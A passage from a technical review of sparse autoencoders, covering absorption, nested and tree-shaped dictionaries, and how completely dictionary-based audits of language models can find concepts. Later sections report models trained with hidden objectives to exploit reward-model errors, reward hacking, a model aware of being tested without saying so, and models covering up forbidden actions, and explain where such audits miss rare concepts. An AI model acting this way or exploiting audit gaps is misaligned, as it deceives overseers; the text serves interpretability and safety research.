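Chanin and colleagues call this failure absorption. A specific latent absorbs the general concept's direction, and the general latent does not fire where it should. A related effect is splitting, in which several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent in a smaller one. In a Gemma Scope dictionary, they found one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm because both latents are easy to find and interpret.

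They first tested absorption on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, using an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the SAE merged those two and recovered the other two. If the strength of the general feature varied slightly, its latent usually still fired alongside the specific one, but at only about a fifth of its normal strength. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty.

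Measuring absorption in a real model requires concepts whose members are known for certain, so Chanin and colleagues used spelling. The word "short", for example, is a child of the concept "starts with S". In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fires on all such words and no others. But it did not fire on "short", and a latent specific to that word fired instead.

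The latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much along that direction as the general latent did. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S when the model was asked for the first letter. This effect came from the latent's "starts with S" component, since switching off the latent had no significant effect after the researchers removed that component.

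To count such cases, they trained a linear probe for each letter on labelled data and looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents.

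This measure probably underestimates the true rate, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorption or the general latent still fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because in later layers the model has already moved the spelling information to the position where it gives its answer.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss so that merging no longer reduces it. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues divided a dictionary of 65,536 latents into five nested groups: the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all of them. Each group reconstructs the activation vector on its own, and the loss adds up the five reconstruction errors.

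Suppose the latent for "animal" is in the smallest group and the latent for "dog" is only in a larger one. For a text about a dog, the smallest group's squared error is 1 if "animal" fires and 2 if it doesn't. Merging the levels therefore adds q to the average error and reduces the penalty by an amount proportional to λ, so it increases the total loss when λ is small.

On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same size. It needed one latent per first letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activation vectors, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. Using ten groups reduced absorption slightly further but made reconstruction and interpretability worse.

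The Matryoshka design assumes that general concepts are more useful for reconstruction than specific ones and so end up in the smaller groups. But a common specific concept can be more useful than a rare general one, so the five groups aren't levels of a tree. The design also doesn't record which latent is the parent of which. In models trained only on board games, where the board state provides known features, Matryoshka SAEs found these features about as well as other SAEs when few latents were active and somewhat less well when many were. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that separate training runs find the same features.

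### Reading one level at a time

Another remedy is to change the encoder. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE around matching pursuit, an older algorithm for sparse signals. The encoder picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains for a set number of steps. Like the decoder that reads a hierarchy level by level, it can detect a specific concept after removing the interference from a general one.

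The matching-pursuit SAE suits a hierarchy in which directions on different levels are perpendicular, while directions on the same level may overlap. Costa and colleagues tested it on 20 artificial concepts, with 11 at the top level and nine children divided equally among three of them. Ordinary SAEs merged the levels. A Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the relations between siblings, unless the overlap within a level was large.

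A short calculation suggests why nesting distorts siblings. If every text about an animal is about one of three equally common kinds, the best single direction for the smallest group of latents is the animal direction a plus the average of the three kinds' directions. The later latents then only have to add each kind's difference from that average. These differences have a cosine of −1/2 with one another, even if the kinds' true directions are perpendicular.

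However, matching pursuit doesn't remove the incentive to merge. For the vector a + d, the merged direction is a better match than either a or d, so the encoder picks it first and finishes in one step instead of two, which matters whenever the number of steps is limited. Results on GPT-2 small fit this explanation. Of the designs that *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared, the matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but significantly more absorption and splitting than a plain Top-K SAE. Costa and colleagues present the matching-pursuit SAE as a way to test assumptions about how models represent concepts, not as a better SAE for general use.

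### Dictionaries with parents and children

The remaining designs build the tree into the network. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave each latent of a Top-K SAE its own small SAE, with 16 or 64 sublatents in a space of four or eight dimensions. A sublatent can fire only if its parent fires, and each parent can have only one active sublatent at a time. The design is based on Park and colleagues' finding that a concept such as "dog" has its own direction and a low-dimensional space for its breeds. In one example, a trained latent for marriage in general had sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

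Muchane and colleagues trained this hierarchical SAE on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed the vectors better than a standard SAE. It also had less absorption, which rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. Part of the better reconstruction may come from extra capacity, because up to 32 sublatents can be active alongside the 32 active parents.

The hierarchical SAE's latents also depended less on the language of the text than the standard SAE's. The researchers translated sentences and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French differed in 9.8 latents out of a possible 16 in the standard SAE and 8.4 in the hierarchical SAE. French and Spanish differed in 7.2 and 5.7, respectively.

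The gate keeps the "animal" latent active on dogs if "dog" is one of its sublatents. But another top-level latent could still merge "animal" and "dog", so the design reduces absorption without ruling it out. The design also has only two levels, so it can't place "terrier" under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal".

Tree SAEs allow more levels. Cao and colleagues arranged about 24,000 latents in two or four layers and gave each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A child can fire only if its parent does. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method periodically takes children that no longer fire and moves them to parents with a large accumulated error.

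Cao and colleagues also criticize the usual way of finding parent-child pairs, which looks for a latent that fires whenever another one does. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens passes this test with almost any child. In one of their Tree SAEs, a latent for words about time, such as "morning" and "weekdays", fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties looked like its child. They therefore train a probe for the child's concept and also require that the parent's and child's directions both be among the five in the dictionary that best match the probe.

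By this standard, Tree SAEs contained substantially more valid pairs than Matryoshka, matching-pursuit and Top-K SAEs. The comparison somewhat favours the Tree SAE, because Cao and colleagues designed its loss to satisfy the condition. The Tree SAE handled absorption about as well as a Matryoshka SAE, and better at small dictionary sizes. Siblings fired together in less than 3% of cases. But many latents never fired because the tree was rigid, and some of the learned pairs still failed the condition.

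Plascencia (2026) reports in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* that Luo and colleagues have also built an SAE that learns features together with their parent-child links, producing a "feature forest".

The table compares the four designs described above that have published tests. Its last column includes only hierarchies the researchers knew in advance, counting a letter and a word that starts with it as two levels.

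| Design | What it assumes about the tree | Levels built in | Known levels in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | General concepts are more useful for reconstruction | Five nested groups, no links | 2 |
| Matching pursuit | Different levels are perpendicular | None | 2 |
| Hierarchical SAE | Each concept has at most one active child at a time | 2 | 2 |
| Tree SAE | Each latent has at most one parent and fires only with it | 2 or 4 | 2 |

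A four-layer Tree SAE produced plausible chains, such as one that separated company names from a general latent and then divided them further. But choosing such chains after training is a much weaker test than recovering a tree with known levels. None of these tests shows that an SAE can recover "animal", "mammal", "dog" and "terrier" as four separate latents that all fire on a text about a terrier.

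### Concepts as sets of examples

An SAE may also represent a concept by a combination of latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. A group of latents then represents the set of inputs on which all of them fire.

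This gives a simple limit on dictionary size. If every concept needs its own group of at most g latents, a dictionary with M latents can represent no more concepts than there are such groups,

M + C(M, 2) + … + C(M, g),

where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j latents out of M. For the tree with 1,111,110 concepts below the root, M must be at least 1,111,110 with single latents, 1,491 with groups of up to two and 189 with groups of up to three. A Top-K SAE must also have room for all the latents in a group to fire at once.

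Meeting the limit is necessary but not sufficient, because the sets also need the right shape. Each ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where every latent in a group fires is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the vectors for several pure breeds of dog surround the vector for mongrels. Any group of latents that fires on all those breeds then also fires on mongrels, however large the dictionary is.

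A group of latents can still identify a concept much better than a single latent can. In an artificial two-dimensional example where other concepts surround the target concept, Zhang and colleagues raised a ReLU SAE's F1 score from 0.405 to 0.887 by using seven latents instead of one. A latent that seems to respond to several unrelated things can therefore help mark one boundary of a concept.

They also checked whether trained dictionaries preserve the order of a known hierarchy. Using 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they looked at nested prefixes, such as "st" within "s". For each prefix, they took the latent that fired on the fewest inputs while covering at least 70% of the matching tokens. In only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs did the longer prefix's latent fire on a proper subset of the shorter prefix's inputs. In 39% of the pairs, both prefixes had the same latent, and in 29% neither latent's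 inputs contained the other's.

Some of these failures occur because the latents track slightly different concepts from the ones the researchers intended. A typical latent for a letter responded to that letter near the start of a word, including in second position. Words starting with "tw" therefore fell under both "t" and "w", and the smallest suitable latent was often the one for "w". The result depends partly on the test, because prefixes are an unusual kind of hierarchy, but latents for weekdays also lay outside the latent for "time".

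When Zhang and colleagues started from the latents in the same dictionaries instead of from human labels, they found a hierarchy of specific latents under more general ones, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. About 70% of the pairs whose upper latent fired on less than 1% of tokens were true cases of a specific and a more general concept. However, 87% of the lower latents fell under an upper latent that fired on more than 1% of tokens.

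Their results also only partly fit the usual account of absorption, in which a child takes over its parent's direction. In one Top-K SAE, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of them activated a latent for the fragment "st". But that latent also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. Almost none of the absorbing latents were subsets of the general one, and about half of the tokens they fired on didn't start with the letter. In most cases the general latent in a Top-K SAE still had a positive value but wasn't among the k strongest. Allowing more latents to fire therefore reduces absorption, but if too many fire, single latents cover several unrelated concepts.

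### 256 features in 64 dimensions

Plascencia's experiment shows that an SAE can fail almost completely even without a hierarchy, which has looked like the main obstacle so far. The experiment follows a detailed protocol from Lionel Levine's MAIS research agenda on when an SAE recovers known features and when it merges them.

The data contain 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature is active in one in 32 texts on average, so about eight are active at once, with strengths between 1 and 2. The features form 128 pairs, and the protocol varies the share of pairs in which one feature can occur only with the other. Plascencia trained a plain ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty on 262,144 such vectors. The features counted as recovered only if each of the 256 had its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the feature's direction and the latent's. A latent counted as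 a merge only if it was close to a combination of two features but not to either one alone.

The full protocol has 165 combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size. Plascencia ran ten of them, each from 20 random starting points, and computed every update on the whole data set. None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full set of features, and none contained a merge. The best-matching latent for a typical feature had a cosine of between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, while the best match among 256 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.34. The SAEs used 10 to 28 times as many latents as there were active features, after adjusting for dictionary size.

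Yet the reconstruction was nearly perfect. The average error, measured as half the squared distance between input and reconstruction, was at most 0.0056, roughly a thousandth of the error of an SAE with no active latents.

Plascencia then ran all 165 combinations with updates on small random batches, the usual way to train SAEs, which was about 64 times faster. None of these 3,300 SAEs recovered all the features or merged any. A third of them had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features, but the other 2,200 had enough. With the best settings, an average of only 4.6% of features had a matching latent. Plascencia tried training for twice as long in one combination, and the typical cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729.

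Dictionary size mattered most. In the runs on the whole data set, doubling it from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. Nesting made little difference. With small batches, the best share was 4.6% when no pairs were nested and 4.5% when all of them were. This suggests that hierarchy alone doesn't explain the failures of SAEs, though it doesn't show that hierarchy is harmless. The protocol also makes each nested child 32 times rarer, so it can't separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity. And absorption can't distort much when hardly any latents align with single features.

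The results contrast with the toy experiments in which SAEs recovered features well. Those experiments did not require superposition, since Chanin and colleagues used four features in 50 dimensions, and Bussmann and colleagues used 20 features in 20 dimensions, with only one or two active on average. Plascencia's features outnumber the dimensions four to one, and many are active at once. Plascencia tested only plain ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, so it is unknown whether Top-K, Matryoshka or tree-shaped SAEs would do better on the same data.

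### Missing from the dictionary or from the vector?

A feature can be present in the activation vector even if the autoencoder has no latent for it. In Plascencia's data, a better decoder could recover many of the features. Given the features' directions, basis pursuit would need roughly 2k ln(256/k) dimensions to identify k active features, so 64 dimensions are enough for about nine. Without nesting, around 70% of the texts have nine or fewer active features. Plascencia also cites an argument by Klindt and colleagues that sparse coding can in principle recover the directions too.

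An SAE's encoder is much weaker than such a decoder, because it makes only one linear readout per latent. Even if it used the true directions as probes, with a threshold of 1, it would not reliably activate the right latents. With eight active features, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.54, which would cause about eight false positives per text and make the encoder miss about one in five of the active features.

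An SAE can also easily rebuild the vectors without finding any features. If its dictionary consists of 64 perpendicular directions and their opposites, one latent from each pair supplies a vector's exact component along that line. These 128 latents rebuild every vector perfectly, with half of them active at any time. The trained SAEs had between 23% and 48% of their latents active, so they may have found something similar.

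The L1 penalty would favour the true features, because their strengths add up to about 12 per text, compared with about 28 for the pairs of opposite directions. This suggests that the encoder is the main problem, not the penalty, but Plascencia's experiment can't show whether the encoder, the number of features, the finite data set or the training process is responsible. The protocol is based on a mathematical result that the best dictionary merges nested features, but this result covers only two features and assumes an encoder that finds the best strengths for every vector.

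Language models may be an easier case. The same ratio of active features to dimensions would mean 512 active features per token at a width of 4,096. Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with averages of 20 to 320 active latents. But nobody knows the true number of active features, and researchers choose the number of active latents before training.

Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes on labelled examples to identify the first letters of words from the same Gemma 2 2B activation vectors that the SAEs had to reconstruct. No SAE had single latents that classified first letters as well as the probes did. Linear probes could detect the general concept, a word's first letter, even for words on which the corresponding latent did not activate.

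## Can an audit based on a learned dictionary be complete?

An auditor who wants to know whether a language model has hidden aims or dangerous knowledge can train an SAE on the model's activation vectors and look through the latents. Another language model usually writes a short description of each latent from the texts on which it fires. The auditor searches these descriptions for ideas such as deception or weapons, and checks which latents fire when the model does something suspicious. Any such latent is a reason to investigate further, but finding none is reassuring only if the dictionary has high completeness, meaning that it contains nearly all the concepts the model represents.

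### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues hid an objective in a language model and asked four teams to find it. They first taught the model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that this training had never rewarded. The teams didn't know how the model had acquired its objective. Three teams found it using SAEs, probing prompts and searches of the training data. Latents that were active on text about reward-model errors gave auditors a lead, which they could check against the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, didn't find the objective.

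This is good evidence that latents can help auditors find a hidden objective. But the teams knew they were looking for something concerning, and the experimenters had planted the objective by training the model on material about it. We also can't tell from one planted objective how often this kind of audit would miss one.

A newer method replaces the fixed list of latents with free text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. They used this method in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases, supported by other methods, where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, automated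 auditors did better with these descriptions and could succeed even without access to that model's training data. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description can leave out anything that contributes little to the vector. SAEs have the same problem, and it is easy to calculate how much they can leave out.

### How much a good score can hide

A hypothetical tree with ten children per node and ten levels below the root has 11.1 billion concepts. Suppose each text is about one of the most specific concepts, and a dictionary has a perfect latent for every concept down to level 7. Those 11.1 million latents cover 0.1% of the tree's concepts.

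The usual quality score for a dictionary is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activation vectors that it reproduces. We can leave out the root, because it is active in every text and doesn't vary. If each level contributes half as much variance as the one above, the dictionary explains

(1 − 2⁻⁷) / (1 − 2⁻¹⁰) = 99.3%

of the variance. The table shows the results for other depths, and for a tree in which all ten levels contribute equally.

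| Levels covered | Latents | Share of concepts | Explained variance, contributions halving | Explained variance, equal contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 111,110 | 0.001% | 97.0% | 50% |
| 1–6 | 1,111,110 | 0.01% | 98.5% | 60% |
| 1–7 | 11,111,110 | 0.1% | 99.3% | 70% |
| 1–8 | 111,111,110 | 1% | 99.7% | 80% |
| 1–9 | 1,111,111,110 | 10% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1–10 | 11,111,111,110 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

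These figures don't estimate the completeness of any real dictionary, because nobody knows how many concepts a real model represents or how much each level contributes. They show that the score barely constrains completeness. Bussmann and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B explained 70% to 72% of the variance, and with that score they could contain nearly all of the model's concepts or 0.1% of them.

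The missing concepts needn't be faint or hard to read. In the tree with equal contributions, random directions in 3,684 dimensions are enough to give every concept a working linear readout when a text has a single topic. A probe could therefore detect any of the 11.1 billion concepts, but the auditor would have to know which one to look for.

A single rare concept has almost no effect on the score. At level 10, each concept occurs in one text out of ten billion. In the tree with halving contributions, removing one such concept from a complete dictionary would lower the explained variance by about 10⁻¹³. A sample of a billion random texts would have a 90% chance of not containing the concept.

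### Rare concepts go missing first

Anthropic researchers measured completeness more directly in 2024. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and searched them for concepts from families that people can list. The model could name every borough of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

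They also looked for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and compared the results with how often each word occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents (those that ever fire). By this rule, a dictionary needs roughly a billion live latents to have a 50% chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, and the largest dictionary had only about 12 million.

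This pattern would produce a dictionary much like the one in the example. If every token were about one of the tree's most specific concepts, all equally common, a concept at level 7 would occur once in 10 million tokens. With 12 million live latents, such a concept would have a slightly better than even chance of having a latent. A concept at level 8 would be ten times rarer, and most concepts in the tree would be rarer still.

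A concept without its own latent can still be present in the rebuilt vector. The researchers give the example of New York City, which can be specified by two latents together, one for large cities that aren't capitals and one for New York State. Such combinations help with reconstruction, but an auditor who reads one description at a time could miss them. Descriptions can also be too specific. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the 2024 work, points out that the latent named after the Golden Gate Bridge fires mostly on text unrelated to the bridge, and warns that such names give a false sense of security.

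The dependence on frequency is a particular problem for audits. A plan to sabotage a test might be relevant in very few texts, and those are the texts an auditor most wants to find. Enlarging the dictionary helps, but its size has to grow in proportion to the concept's rarity.

### The part that no latent explains

Researchers call the part of the activation vectors that a dictionary fails to rebuild "dark matter". Shi and colleagues include it among the documented failures of these methods. Its share of the variance can differ greatly from the share of concepts the dictionary misses. In the tree with halving contributions, dark matter makes up 0.7% of the variance and contains 99.9% of the concepts.

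Dark matter can also come from concepts that the dictionary already has. An L1 penalty pushes every strength towards zero, so it makes active latents weaker than they should be. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this in a toy model with known features. Correcting the strengths without changing any direction closed 91% of the reconstruction gap of an SAE trained with this penalty. The corrected strengths were 22.5% higher on average.

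Another way to judge the loss is to put the rebuilt vectors back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that substituting the output of a leading SAE of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. The dictionaries were therefore missing something useful, but Bushnaq also noted that a dictionary could capture only half of the features, or a tenth, and still raise the prediction error by only a small fraction of a unit. So good predictions don't prove that a dictionary is complete, and neither does a high explained variance.

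In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) treat the number of features in a real network as undefined and instead estimate a number of "effective features". They compute each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of these shares. If all latents have equal shares, e^H equals the number of latents. They designed this number to measure how many neurons a network would need to avoid interference.

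The effective number of features would greatly underestimate the number of concepts in a hierarchy. The ten-level tree with equal strengths at every level has 11.1 billion concepts, but a complete dictionary would have only 10^6.5, or about 3.2 million, effective features, because the many rare concepts have tiny shares. A dictionary that stops at level 7 would have 70,000, and an auditor couldn't tell from that number that three levels are missing.

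### Training the dictionary again

If two dictionaries for the same model differ, at least one of them is probably incomplete. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting values. Larger dictionaries overlapped less with each other than smaller ones did, and allowing more latents to fire at once also reduced the overlap. Longer training increased it. The overlap was much lower for Llama 8B than for the smaller models.

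Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this for single latents in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 Top-K SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the same layer of GPT-2, and counted how often a latent from one SAE had a counterpart in the others. Two latents counted as counterparts if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46°. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared in nearly all of the SAEs or in almost none.

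The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Their descriptions more often concerned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Switching them off had little effect on reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many to make up for their lower frequency.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents occupy nearly the same subspace in every SAE, which suggests that they aren't just noise and that the SAEs often find the same part of the activation space but divide it up differently. In a plane, for example, two latents along the horizontal and vertical axes can represent the same vectors as two along the diagonals, if strengths can be negative. When the researchers used artificial features confined to a few dimensions, the SAEs again recovered the subspace, but their latents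 didn't match the individual features.

For an audit, this means that a missing latent doesn't imply a missing concept. The concept's direction can lie entirely within the space the dictionary covers even when no latent points along it. Training several SAEs gives the auditor more chances of finding a latent that does. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries from the most reproducible ones. After brief tuning, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs. An auditor looking for rare concepts would do better to keep the whole pool, because the unstable latents this selection removes are also the rarer ones.

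One might hope to estimate the number of missing concepts from the overlap, as ecologists do with animals. They catch and mark n₁ fish, later catch n₂ fish from the same lake, and count the number m that already have a mark. The estimate for the whole lake is n₁n₂/m. Two dictionaries of 16,384 latents that share 75% of them would give

16,384² / 12,288 ≈ 21,800

concepts, so each dictionary would be 75% complete.

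This estimate is valid only if every concept has the same chance of being caught, independently in each dictionary. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet contradict that assumption, because common concepts are much easier to catch. In the hypothetical tree, two dictionaries that both stop at level 7 share all their latents, so the formula would give 11.1 million concepts and a completeness of 100%, when the true completeness is 0.1%. The formula can also overestimate the number of concepts, because it counts different ways of dividing the same subspace as different concepts. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit. A low overlap between dictionaries is still a useful warning against relying on just one.

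### Good scores with random parts

With artificial data, researchers know every feature and can measure completeness exactly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features with random directions, with an average of 20 active per vector. They matched each SAE to the data by giving it 3,200 latents and setting the number of active latents to 20.

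When all features were equally common, the Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. So Plascencia's experiment, in which plain ReLU SAEs found very few features, doesn't mean that every SAE must fail when features outnumber dimensions.

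The researchers then made some features up to 20,000 times more common than others, which is closer to what they expected in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The Top-K SAE recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The explained variance stayed high because, by a short calculation, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations under this distribution of frequencies.

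Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the standard evaluations for real models would detect a poor dictionary. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, along with versions in which they froze some parts at random values or kept them close to those values. One version had fixed random dictionary directions. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the dictionary.

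| Evaluation | Trained SAE | Version with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that such scores can't prove a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. They are weaker evidence that ordinary latents are meaningless, because the versions with random parts still learned a lot. With a fixed dictionary, the encoder can still learn which texts should activate each latent, and the descriptions depend on those texts. Under the cosine limit of 0.8, a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can also turn towards it until their cosine is 0.6, far above the value of about 0.02 that is typical for two random directions at Gemma's width.

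### Latents that match but stay silent

Auditors often estimate the direction of a concept from examples, find the latent with the most similar direction and treat the concept as found. Bal tested whether such latents fire when the concept is present, using a toy model that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and kept 22 of them. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90, counting opposite directions as matches, but two of these latents never fired for their feature. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 failed in this way.

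The failures in the well-trained SAE came from pairs of features that point in opposite directions. A single latent lies on the same line as both, so a comparison that ignores the sign counts it as a match for both. But a latent fires only when its readout is positive, so it responds to just one of the two features, and a monitor that relied on it would never detect the other. Bal could still steer the model towards that other feature by pushing the activation vector in the direction opposite to the latent's. Most failures in the poorly trained SAE happened because other latents had larger readouts and took all the available places.

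Bal then checked a public SAE for GPT-2 small against a list of 83 concepts from unrelated subjects. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. A few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. The dictionary may lack fewer than 76 of the model's concepts, because GPT-2 small may not represent all of them and Bal's estimates of their directions may be inaccurate. Seven latents are also too few to reliably estimate how often a matching latent fails to fire.

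Causal tests can catch these errors. The auditor switches off a latent, or adds its direction to the vector, and checks whether the model's output changes as expected. Such tests can also reveal absorption, as they did for the word "short". They make the existing entries in a dictionary more trustworthy but can't add missing ones.

### Is there a list to complete?

An audit's completeness is the fraction of the model's concepts that it covers, which assumes that the concepts are separate items we could count in principle. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay from Apollo Research, argues that even a perfect list would leave out important information. If we had accurate descriptions of 100 million features and knew exactly when each one was active, we still wouldn't know why their directions are arranged as they are. In some language models, for instance,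 the days of the week and the months lie on circles in the correct order. The list would include each month but not the circle, which a model may use to calculate with dates.

The months also show how hard it is to say what belongs on the list. Twelve points on a circle have 132 runs of between one and eleven consecutive months, such as "March", "June to August" or "November to February". A single straight line can separate any of these runs from the other months, so each has a linear readout with a threshold. We could say that the model represents 132 concepts, or twelve months, or one position on a circle. An SAE with four latents, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, could reconstruct all twelve points perfectly. It would leave no dark matter, even though it had no latent for March.

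The essay suggests that SAEs might work well even if models don't compute with a list of features. In a space where distance reflects meaning, sentences about similar things form clusters. An SAE could learn these clusters, each with a sensible description, even though they are only a by-product of how the space is organized. The essay's author expects that a better theory may add to superposition or replace it.

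Cammarata objects to starting from a list of features for a different reason. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* contrasts studying a network's actual neurons and how they connect with assuming a list of features and designing ever more complicated methods to extract them. Cammarata prefers to start with the neurons, which have the advantage that their number is known. But an auditor could examine every neuron and still miss a concept that depends on a combination of them.

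These objections make it doubtful that all of a model's concepts form one list with a definite length. If there is no such list, "90% complete" has no meaning until the auditor says which concepts count. Hierarchies of concepts could still be real, since the held-out words and shuffled controls in earlier experiments are good evidence that models have readable directions for "animal" or "part of Japan".

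### Asking about one concept at a time

An auditor who chooses a concept in advance doesn't need a complete list. With labelled examples, the auditor can train a linear probe for that concept, whether or not any SAE has a suitable latent. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies this to reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and built probes to detect it in real time. Such probes can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to train them on.

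Dictionaries trained on a chosen subject are a compromise between a probe and a general list. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, but only in texts about virology, which make up a thousandth of that text. Within the virology texts, it occurs once in a million tokens. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also holds there, a million live latents, rather than a billion, should give the concept an even chance of having a latent. The auditor still has to choose the right subject, and good coverage of virology does not show whether the model has a hidden aim that affects its behaviour elsewhere.

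The largest interpretability teams have also moved away from complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team, which had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully, announced a similar change in December 2026. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so it is riskier to rely on what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. The team also investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

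This kind of investigation needs less from a dictionary than a general safety certificate does. The auditor knows what the model did and when, and can look for the cause in the activation vectors from that moment.

### Claims that an audit can support

An auditor's most secure claim is that they found a concept, but how much this means depends on the test they used. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about features, from being present in the activation vector to explaining what the network computes. A probe that can read a concept supports a claim near the bottom of this scale. To support a claim near the top, the auditor has to change the feature and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

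An audit can also support a claim that a particular concept was rare or absent in a set of texts, if the auditor states the detector's sensitivity. Suppose a probe for sabotage recognizes 270 of 300 test cases, a sensitivity of 90%, and raises no alarm on a million randomly chosen texts. If the concept were active in a fraction f of all such texts, the chance of no alarm would be (1 − 0.9f)^1,000,000, which falls to 5% when f is about 3.3 in a million. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the concept is active in fewer than about 3.3 texts per million, ignoring the uncertainty in the 90% estimate.

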